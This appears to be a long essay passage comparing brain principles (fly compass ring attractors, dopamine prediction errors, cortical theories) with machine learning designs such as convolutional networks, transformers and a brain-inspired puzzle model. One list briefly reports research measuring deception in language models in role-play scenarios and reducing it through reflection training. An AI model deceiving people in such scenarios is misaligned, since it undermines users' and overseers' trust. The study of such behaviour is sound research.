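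Nobody could check the wiring in a rat, but in fruit flies the compass neurons form an actual ring, in a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman imaged these neurons in 2015 while flies walked on a floating ball inside a virtual-reality arena. They saw one bump of activity, which moved round the ring as the fly turned. There was still only one bump when the arena displayed two identical stripes, so the activity did not just map the visual scene. In darkness the bump kept following the fly's turns, with gradually increasing error. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

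These observations fitted the theory, but the ring might only have been displaying a result computed elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by using a laser to create an artificial bump at a different position. As the new bump grew, the old one disappeared. After they turned the laser off, the artificial bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. If the cells had only inhibited one another, without special links between neighbours, the bump should sometimes have jumped to a distant position. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) quotes Jayaraman calling the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

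The turning mechanism also matched. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) studied neurons that receive the compass signal and send their output back to the ring slightly to one side. Neurons from the left half of the brain shift the signal clockwise, and those from the right half shift it anticlockwise. On average, these neurons fired 5.6 more spikes a second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. By blocking the neurons' output, the researchers also showed that the compass neurons' activity depended on it.

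Electron microscopy later revealed the connections. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) reports that the fly's circuit contains the core components of a ring attractor and some connections that nobody had predicted. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) then mapped every neuron in the surrounding region. Theorists modeling the rat brain had described the main features of the ring attractor's wiring about 20 years before anyone saw it in an insect.

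The principle also seems to hold in more than one species. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) models this circuit in fruit flies and locusts, where it is wired differently. Both versions can work as ring attractors, but the fly's responds faster to turns and the locust's tolerates more noise.

### How finely the compass is tuned

The original theory assumed many neurons, since a ring with only a few positions should be able to hold only a few headings. The fly has far fewer neurons than theorists thought necessary. Yet *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that the bump drifted towards particular headings when flies stopped walking in the dark.

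In their model, the connection between two cells with preferred headings *θ<sub>j</sub>* and *θ<sub>k</sub>* has the strength

*W<sub>jk</sub>* = *J*<sub>I</sub> + *J*<sub>E</sub> cos(*θ<sub>j</sub>* − *θ<sub>k</sub>*)

Here *J*<sub>I</sub> is a negative number that sets the overall inhibition, and *J*<sub>E</sub> sets how strongly similar cells excite one another. With invented values of −2 and 4, cells 45 degrees apart excite each other with a strength of about 0.8, while cells on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other with a strength of 6. For most values of *J*<sub>E</sub>, a ring of six cells has a few favoured headings, and the bump slides to one of them. Noorman and colleagues proved, however, that at exactly three values (2.4, 4 and 12) the bump can rest at any heading. But a ring this small is sensitive to noise and to slight errors in tuning.

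In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) built models from the compass wiring of four flies and trained the models to hold a heading. They were accurate to within 2 degrees, but changing every connection strength by 1% raised the errors to between 10 and 28 degrees. A model trained on one fly's wiring performed at about chance on another's, and could fail even on a different reconstruction of the same fly.

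A real fly's compass degrades gradually in darkness, so flies must either keep adjusting their connections or have a more tolerant arrangement than these models. Other modellers used a different training method on real wiring and got sturdier networks, so the fragility may come partly from how Yad and Nabila trained theirs. Still, their result is another reason not to fill gaps in a copy of one animal's brain with values fitted to a different animal.

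The wiring by itself does not guarantee a good compass either. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compared the fly's wiring with shuffled versions, over a wide range of plausible values for the properties that a wiring map leaves out. The real wiring was better at tracking turns in 46–49% of cases and the shuffled wiring in less than 10%. In the rest, the two differed little.

### From heading to behaviour

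Flies steer by the compass. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes experiments in which researchers briefly stimulated the turning neurons while a fly walked in a steady direction. This made the bump jump. The fly typically turned to compensate, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been.

Other neurons represent the direction the fly is trying to go. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* reports an experiment in which these goal neurons were activated at two places about half the structure's width apart. If a goal neuron's position encodes the goal, the fly should switch between headings about 180 degrees apart. The headings differed by 166 degrees on average.

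The compass also learns, much as Skaggs and colleagues had proposed. Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, gave flies conflicting cues about their direction. The more informative cue had more influence on the bump, and the flies used a familiar cue to relearn the position of a less familiar one. A ring attractor with adjustable connections from the senses could explain all these results.

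The compass circuit encodes only the fly's heading, which is a single number, and a fly needs much more than that to find food. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* describes flies that follow the edge of an odour plume by leaving it and returning. The compass stays aligned with the fly's heading throughout and does not change when the odour appears, so the fly has to store the location of the plume's edge elsewhere.

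### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

The principle proposed for dopamine came from computer science. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method, called temporal-difference learning, that lets a program learn from rewards that arrive late. They drew on psychologists' theories of conditioning, but they wrote the rule for machines before anyone had found it in a brain. At each step the program calculates an error:

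*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

*V*(now) is the reward the program predicts from its present situation onwards, *r* is the reward it has just received, and *V*(next) is the reward it predicts from the situation it has reached. The factor *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive *δ* means that the outcome was better than predicted. The program then adds a fraction of *δ* to *V*(now) to make its next prediction more accurate.

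Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and one unit of juice follows a second later. Take *γ* as 0.9, and treat the expected reward before the light as zero because nothing signals when it will appear. The errors are:

| Event | *δ* before learning | *δ* after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| The juice arrives | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
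| The juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the program corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error each time, the value of the light is 0.1 after the first pairing, 0.19 after the second and about 0.88 after the twentieth. As that value grows, the error moves from the juice to the light.

Wolfram Schultz had seen this pattern in monkeys when he recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. The neurons fired in response to unexpected juice. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead. As *Addiction as a disorder of belief* recounts, their firing fell below its normal rate if the expected reward did not come. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that these neurons broadcast *δ* to the rest of the brain.

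### Whether animals learn from the signal

In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested in rats whether the dopamine signal causes learning, which recordings alone could not show. They used an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts sugar learns little about a light presented with the tone, because the sugar is expected and there is no error to learn from. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, creating an artificial error, the rats did learn about the light.

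This is good evidence that dopamine can drive learning, but it doesn't show what the animal learns. In the 1997 theory, the cue gains value, a single number for how much reward to expect. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence that prediction errors contribute to much more than learning this value. In 2020, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reported three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The cues did not gain value. The rats associated them with the particular events that came next, even when those events were not rewarding. If this is right, the dopamine signal may still mark a surprise, but the brain uses it to learn about more than reward.

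Dabney and colleagues (2020) revised the theory differently, again using an idea from machine learning. In the original version, all dopamine neurons signal the same error, measured against the average expected reward. In their distributional version, some neurons respond more to good surprises and others more to bad ones, so each learns a different prediction.

For example, suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A neuron that weights good and bad surprises equally settles at a prediction of 5. One that weights good surprises three times as heavily settles at the value *V* where 3 × (10 − *V*) = *V*, which is 7.5. One with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. A population of neurons with different weightings can represent the whole range of likely rewards, which a single average cannot.

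Dabney and colleagues found this variety in recordings from mice. Lowet and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in the striatum, a major target of dopamine, also carry information about the spread of rewards. Removing the dopamine input disrupted that information but left information about the average reward intact. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence for a distributional code, which refines the prediction-error theory, but they do not settle whether that theory is right.

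### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed that dopamine neurons signal when an event is worth finding a cause for, and do not calculate a prediction error. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that receives a reward looks back for its cause by comparing how often a cue came before a reward with how often the cue occurred overall.

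Looking forward from a cue can lead to a different conclusion than looking back from a reward. Suppose a light precedes all ten of the rewards an animal receives but also comes on 90 times without one. A reward follows the light only 10% of the time, but the light is an excellent candidate for the cause because it preceded every reward.

Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times without a cue. The dopamine response to each drop grew over time, as ANCCR predicts. A standard prediction-error model predicts that the response would stay the same or shrink as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

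ANCCR also makes the unusual prediction that animals learn more from each reward when rewards come further apart. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in this model the memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the usual interval between rewards. In 2026 *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reported the predicted pattern in mice across many conditions. When rewards came ten times as far apart, the mice learned about ten times as much from each one, so they learned about the same amount in an hour however many times the cue and reward had occurred together. Standard models learn a fixed fraction from each pairing, so they predict more learning from more pairings. Someone could make the learning rate in a prediction-error model depend on the interval, but ANCCR gives a reason for that dependence.

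Other results support prediction error. Qian and colleagues trained mice on a cue that predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards that made the cue less informative. Uncued extra rewards weakened the learned association more than extra rewards that had their own cue. A forward-looking prediction error implies this result, because the separate cue accounts for the extra rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replied in January 2026 that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every reward still followed a cue of some kind, and a retrospective model would also preserve the association.

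This argument is unresolved. Both sides accept that dopamine neurons respond to surprising rewards and to the cues that predict them, and that the signal helps animals learn. They disagree about which calculation produces the signal, and each side can explain many of the other's results by adding enough assumptions to its own model.

Even if the original equation is correct, it covers only a limited part of behaviour. It explains how cues come to attract an animal, and researchers have tried to extend it to addiction, which they treat as a fault in the same learning process. But the equation applies only once the brain has divided the world into situations it can assign values to. It does not explain how a rat recognises a lever or moves its paw to press it.

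### One algorithm for the neocortex

The neocortex makes up most of the human brain's volume, so a principle that covered all of it would explain far more than a compass or a learning signal. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed such a principle in 1978. In the 1950s he had found that vertically stacked neurons in the cortex's touch area respond to the same kind of stimulus, and he called these stacks columns. *The life of the cortical column* traces how he extended the idea to the entire cortex. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". In his view, every column processes its input the same way, and areas do different jobs only because they receive different inputs.

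Part of his evidence was a finding that narrow cylinders of cortex contain about 110 neurons almost everywhere. But in 2008 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons beneath a given area of cortical surface varies about threefold between primate species.

The columns are also hard to find. Neural responses can change abruptly every half millimetre or so, but *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains that stained tissue has no matching boundaries. Mountcastle then suggested a smaller unit, the minicolumn, with stronger connections inside it than to its neighbours. But in one example from a cat's visual cortex, 90% of the synapses were with neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the minicolumn. *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns* notes that the motor cortex has a more complicated arrangement than the areas where researchers first described columns.

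These findings are evidence against the column as a standard component, but weaker evidence against a common algorithm. An algorithm can run across continuous tissue, and areas could follow the same rule with different numbers of cells.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory produced the most striking support for Mountcastle. Starting in the 1980s, Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, and the auditory cortex developed with visual input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that its neurons responded to lines at particular angles and formed a map of those angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

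Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the ferrets could use the rewired auditory cortex to see. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the animals to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. During training, the light appeared only where the normal side would process it. When the researchers then showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the light spout. They still did so after the researchers destroyed the remaining normal visual pathway on that side, but not after the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed too.

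The experiments show that input shapes what a cortical area does far more than a fixed plan for each area would allow. They do not identify the algorithm, or even show that there is only one. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and their map of angles was less orderly, so the auditory cortex kept some of its own properties. Hearing and vision are also both senses, and nobody has shown that the areas used for planning could take over vision in the same way.

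### Predictive coding

Rao and Ballard (1999) proposed predictive coding, an algorithm in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in return. If *x* is the activity at the lower level, *r* is the higher level's estimate of what is causing it, and *W* converts estimates into predictions, then the error is *e* = *x* − *Wr*. The higher level changes *r* to reduce the error, and slower changes to *W* improve its predictions.

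Suppose *x*, *W* and *r* are single numbers, with *x* = 10, *W* = 2 and *r* = 4. The prediction is 8 and the error *e* is 2. If the higher level changes *r* by 0.1 × *W* × *e*, then *r* rises to 4.4 and the error falls to 1.2. Repeating this brings *r* to 5, where the prediction is correct and the error signal stops.

Rao and Ballard trained their network on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its error units responded strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. Lines in photographs usually continue, so the higher level predicted long lines more accurately than short ones.

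If the cortex works like this, surprising events should produce error signals that travel upwards from sensory areas. Some results are consistent with this prediction. Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012) had mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the scene while the animals kept running. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch.

But neurons also adapt, responding less to anything repeated, so a new image can produce a large response without any prediction. Westerberg and colleagues separated the two explanations in a preprint posted in 2024. They showed mice and monkeys sequences of images in which a change was sometimes expected and sometimes not. Early visual areas responded strongly to a change even when the animals had good reason to expect it. Responses to violations of expectation appeared mainly in higher areas and did not spread upwards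 from the senses, which the theory requires them to do.

This is a serious problem for predictive coding as a general account of the cortex. Its defenders can reply that passively watching images is a poor test, and that prediction matters more when an animal's own movements cause what it sees, as they did in the corridor, but that would make the theory narrower. The many versions of predictive coding also make different claims about which neurons carry the errors, so a result that refutes one may not refute another.

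### Hawkins's theory

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, gives Mountcastle's columns a larger role. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, which he published with colleagues in 2017, proposes that every column in the sensory cortex learns complete objects. In most accounts of vision, by contrast, low-level areas detect simple features and only high-level areas recognise objects.

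Someone who touches a cup with one fingertip has to move the finger to identify it. In the theory, the column for that fingertip combines each sensation with its location on the cup, so it learns that the cup has a curved lip at the top and a handle at the side. Someone who grasps the cup with the whole hand can recognise it at once, because many columns share their evidence and settle on an object that fits all of it.

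Hawkins's theory requires every column to have a signal for location relative to the object. Long and Zhang (2021) found cells in the touch area of the rat's cortex that resemble the navigation cells of other brain regions, including some that fire at regularly spaced places. This is encouraging because the theory borrows its location signal from such cells. However, the cells tracked where the rat was in a room, and the theory needs cells that track where a whisker or finger is on an object. Nobody has yet shown such cells throughout the cortex, or disrupted them to see whether recognition fails. The 2017 paper also models columns with clear boundaries, although it describes gradual change as the more general rule.

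Mountcastle's proposal could be right even if both later theories are wrong. It is also the hardest of the three to refute, because two brain areas that behave differently might be running different algorithms or the same one with different settings.

### From components to whole animals

Theory came before the decisive experiments on both the fly's compass and dopamine, and it helped experimenters decide what to measure and predict what should happen when they intervened. Allen and Greaves warned that the brain's complexity would slow discovery, but it did not prevent progress in these cases. Having a theory first is not enough, though, since predictive coding and Hawkins's theory also preceded most of their tests. Progress seems to depend on whether researchers can measure the quantity in the theory. They can see which way a fly is facing and choose when a rat gets sugar, but they cannot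 directly measure what a patch of cortex is predicting.

The compass may also be an unusually easy case. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. In mammals, researchers may therefore find the rules of learning more easily than neat circuits for particular skills, as Lillicrap and Kording expected.

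Even in flies, the known principles cover only parts of the animal's behaviour, with large gaps between them. Mineault calls getting an intact wiring map to run the full loop from sensation to movement "a research-grade problem". An engineer who built a machine with a ring attractor and a dopamine-like learning signal would still have to decide how it recognises food, when it should stop foraging and flee, and how it moves its legs. Neuroscientists have partial answers to these questions but have not combined them into principles that produce the full behaviour of any animal.

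## Machines built with and without ideas from the brain

AI researchers have built capable machines without waiting for neuroscientists to fill those gaps, and their results test the claim about principles. An idea from the brain that makes a machine work is probably a principle rather than an accident of biology. If machines can do the same work without such ideas, people need the brain's principles less than Kurzweil supposed.

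### From nerve cells to convolutional networks

The artificial neuron comes from a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They reduced a nerve cell to a unit that fires when enough of its inputs are active, and showed that such units can carry out logical operations. A modern unit still adds up its inputs:

*y* = *φ*(Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* + *b*)

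Here the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the inputs, the *w<sub>i</sub>* are their weights, *b* makes the unit more or less active overall, and *φ* converts the total into an output. The formula leaves out spikes, chemical messengers and the shape of the cell. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) point out in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that John von Neumann also drew on the little he knew about the brain when he designed the architecture that ordinary computers still use.

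The brain's influence on machine design is clearest in computer vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found "simple" cells, which respond to a line at one angle in one place, and "complex" cells, which respond to a line at one angle anywhere in a small area. They proposed that each complex cell combines the output of several simple cells. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network, the neocognitron, from alternating layers modelled on these two kinds of cells.

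To see how the layers work, suppose a row of six pixels has brightness values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5. The first layer subtracts each pixel from the one to its right and gets 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the result is 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. A unit in the next layer takes the largest of these numbers, which is 5 both times, so it detects the edge wherever the edge is in the row.

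In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of this type to read handwritten digits from American postal codes, and it misread about 5% of the digits in a test. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers, because units that detected the same pattern in different places shared one set of weights. In 2012 a much larger network of this type, called a convolutional network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom in AI.

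The alternating layers in convolutional networks were based on studies of the cat's visual cortex. Their shared weights didn't come from biology, since a neuron in one part of the cortex has no known way to copy the synapses of a neuron elsewhere. Neither did backpropagation, the method LeCun used to train them.

The origin of experience replay is harder to trace. A program learning a video game sees long runs of nearly identical frames, and it learns poorly from them in order. With replay, it stores recent experience and learns from random samples of it. DeepMind used replay in a program that learned 49 Atari games, and reported in 2015 that turning it off cut the program's score on *Breakout* from about 317 to about 10. DeepMind's researchers called replay biologically inspired, because cells in a rat's hippocampus that are active while it explores fire together again while it sleeps. But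 the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced replay in the early 1990s to make better use of scarce experience, before the best-known evidence from rats appeared in 1994. Engineers may have independently found a method that had already evolved in the brain.

### Backpropagation and transformers

Most networks now learn by backpropagation, which is an application of calculus. It works out how much each unit contributed to the network's mistake, starting at the output and moving backwards. The error signal for a unit *j* is

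*δ<sub>j</sub>* = *φ*′(*a<sub>j</sub>*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>jk</sub>* *δ<sub>k</sub>*

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the unit's total input, *φ*′ is the slope of *φ* at that point, the *δ<sub>k</sub>* are the error signals of the units it feeds, and the *w<sub>jk</sub>* are the weights of those connections. If a unit feeds two others with weights of 2 and −1, their errors are 0.3 and 0.1, and the slope is 1, its own error signal is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

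A neuron that learned by backpropagation would need information about the strength of its synapses onto other cells and precise error signals from those cells. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that nothing in the brain seems to work this way. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues showed that simple networks still learn when error signals travel back through fixed random weights. The brain might therefore achieve something similar by cruder means, but nobody has shown that it does.

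The transformer, the design behind today's language models, owes still less to neuroscience. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation. At each word, it scores the relevance of every word available to it, converts the scores to percentages, and uses these as weights to average the information stored at those words. If two words score 2 and 0, for example, their weights are about 88% and 12%. Engineers call this attention, and Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain loosely inspired it. The likeness is slight, because people keep only a few things in mind and lose them within seconds, while a transformer can retrieve anything in its input again.

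Language models learn first by predicting the next word of a text, and nobody derived them from a model of the brain. Their behaviour is nevertheless sophisticated. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which contains several measurements of it:

- The researchers started Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers for it with plainly wrong statements, such as the wrong capital of a country. The model went on to argue for the wrong statement only 3% of the time. It nearly always corrected itself or stopped.
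- The same model could work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any steps. The intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared inside it in the right order.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, learned to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In 100 role-play scenarios where nobody asked for reflection, its deception score then fell from 0.38 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

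Another language model scored the last test, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Even so, the builders of these systems clearly did not need a reverse-engineered brain to make them.

### The bitter lesson

Some people conclude that working from the brain was always an indirect way to build intelligent machines. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, said that Kurzweil had picked a very hard approach that could take decades. Voss would rather define the problem and solve it with whatever technology is available.

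Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes his conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation" have been the most effective by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, early programs built on human knowledge of the task lost to later ones that used far more computing power to search or learn. Rogers distinguishes a hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods built on computation.

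The soft reading has good support, even for convolutional networks, whose design came from research on the cat's brain. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer to recognise images without a convolutional network's built-in layers of local detectors. It did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. In this case the idea from biology mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

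The hard reading of Sutton's lesson goes too far. Rogers asks whose knowledge the lesson is about, which is a good question because language models learn from text that people wrote. They depend heavily on human knowledge even though nobody programs it in. Sutton's examples also concern knowledge about particular tasks, whereas a learning rule discovered in a brain would be a general method that improves with more computing power. His argument gives no reason to stop looking for such a rule.

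### Whether brains and networks share a principle

The same history can also be read as showing that engineers did find one of the brain's principles, which is that large networks of simple units learn most of their abilities from experience if they get enough of it. This may apply to the cortex as much as to a language model.

The main objection is that people need much less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, roughly 150,000 times as many. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay, argues that such comparisons leave out most of what people learn from. Someone who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades seeing and moving, much as a language model goes through general training before anyone adapts it to a task.

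In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that developers have made training much more efficient in recent years and thinks they have mostly widened and improved the data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* attributes the gap between brains and artificial networks to strategy. It proposes that brains are extremely large networks that learn fast from small, varied sets of experience, and that artificial networks might become more human-like if trained the same way. If this is right, brains and artificial networks already share the important principle but apply it differently. Testing the proposal would require a large experiment.

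Zador and 26 coauthors, including LeCun, Hawkins, Lillicrap and Kording, think neuroscience should supply what is missing. They call the field they want to build NeuroAI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel jump through trees. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. The plan resembles Moravec's, and they quote him in support of it, but they expect much more help from neuroscience than he did.

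Engineers could borrow two principles of movement from the brain. In partial autonomy, low-level circuits keep working when higher ones send no instructions. In amortised control, movements first worked out by slow planning gradually become fast reflexes.

They also point to energy use. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, nearly 300 times less. The comparison is a little unfair, since millions of people can use the model once it is trained.

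Some of their criticisms of language models, such as weak causal reasoning, describe the systems of 2022 and apply less to later ones. Their criticism of machines' physical abilities has held up better. They wrote that no machine could forage for berries, or fetch a chess set from a shelf, set up the pieces and play. Robots are still far worse than animals at handling unfamiliar objects.

Neuroscience won't necessarily close the gap. Engineers have recently improved walking robots by training controllers in simulation, with little help from studies of the spinal cord. The case for NeuroAI would be much stronger if applying a principle from animals produced a better robot than spending the same effort on simulation and data.

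### Byrnes on the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that neuroscience could be enough to build a brain-like machine long before it explains the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he separates what a circuit does from how it does it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the range of human abilities.)

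Byrnes's first example is a chip circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 through simulated evolution rather than by designing it. It worked with just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. The circuit relied on electrical side effects and ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects brains to be full of such tricks and thinks people may never understand all of them.

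An engineer who needs only a circuit's function can ignore the biological tricks that produce it. Biologists have studied the lobster's stomach circuit for decades and still cannot fully explain it, but it produces a rhythm, which Byrnes says he could do in one line of code.

Byrnes applies this to the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards. Like Lillicrap and Kording, he thinks that someone building a similar machine would need the learning algorithm, not an account of everything an adult brain has learned.

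He is less hopeful about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks evolution stored instincts. An instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499 others, and no simple rule would describe its purpose. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than a full account of a 100-neuron worm, since any detail of the worm might matter only once in several generations.

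Byrnes admits to a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that people already vaguely understand the cortex's algorithms. His argument also depends on the cortex being uniform, which neuroscientists have not established. The lobster example makes the task look easier than it is, because a sentence can specify a rhythm completely, whereas "learn quickly from little data" is only a goal, and the difficulty lies in how to achieve it. His claim that an engineer can leave out most of the biology is more convincing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he discusses why brain-inspired methods may still be the most plausible route to AGI.

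### A brain-inspired design taken apart

When a brain-inspired machine does well, the idea from the brain may not be the reason. Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient reported an apparent success in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Their design follows the idea that the brain processes information in a hierarchy and at several speeds. A slow module handles planning, and a fast one works out the details. The model then feeds its draft answer back through both modules until a learned signal ends the process.

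The model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model has only 27 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, checked the result on hidden puzzles and got 32%. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, its researchers describe what happened when they changed one part at a time:

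| Change to the model or its training | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 percentage points, and about equal when neither model refined its answers |
| One round of refinement during training instead of none | Up 13 percentage points |
| Eight passes during training instead of one | Doubled |
| Training only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
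| 30 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

The repeated refinement therefore helped a lot and the hierarchy only a little. Even the 5-point gap may overstate the hierarchy's value, because the transformer used less computing power and ARC Prize had not tuned it.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's later Tiny Recursive Model replaced the two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% and won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025. Both it and the earlier two-module model rely on a label that identifies each puzzle, and they must see that label in training, so neither works out an unfamiliar puzzle the way a person does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the newer model got nothing right when researchers replaced the label with a blank or random one.

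ARC Prize notes that the refinement loop used by Wang and colleagues resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design with a similar loop, so engineers already had the idea. Wang and colleagues describe their loop as recurrent connectivity, and a supporter of brain-inspired design could argue that refinement is the idea from biology that worked, because brains are full of feedback loops. General-purpose language models have since scored far higher on the same puzzles.

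### Comparing activity in networks and brains

Other researchers look for shared principles by comparing a network's activity with a brain's. They show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network, fit a formula that predicts each neuron's firing from the network's units, and test the formula on new pictures. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it tended to predict the firing of neurons in a high-level visual area. This suggested that engineers were converging on the brain's method without trying to.

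Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that such predictions reveal little about mechanism, because ordinary pictures do not separate the possible causes of a response. Suppose a neuron responds to round things and a network's unit responds to orange things. If the pictures show only oranges and grey bricks, the unit's responses predict the neuron's perfectly. A picture of an orange brick would reveal the difference, because only the unit would respond to it.

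In a similar earlier experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the outline about 96% of the time. A standard network did so about 22% of the time. *MindSet* (2024) provides a toolbox for running many such psychological experiments on networks.

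Some defenders of the comparisons replied that a network is one hypothesis among many, so a failed test is a reason to build a better network. Others pointed out that the older psychological models cannot process a photograph. In an interview published by The Transmitter (2025), Aran Nayebi added that two brains of the same species also respond differently to the same stimulus. Researchers need to know how well one brain predicts another before they can call a network a poor match.

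Networks have also passed a harder test than correlation. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues fitted networks to recordings from the visual cortex of mice, used them to design the picture that should excite each neuron most, and showed the pictures to the same mice. The neurons responded more strongly to these pictures than to the standard textbook patterns. This is good evidence that the networks capture what makes a neuron fire, though their internal steps could differ from the brain's.

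However, the trend of 2014 has weakened. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that as networks reach or exceed human accuracy, their match to primate vision has levelled off and in some cases got worse. This suggests that learning at scale is not enough to produce the brain's method, because the match should otherwise have kept improving.

### A global workspace that nobody designed

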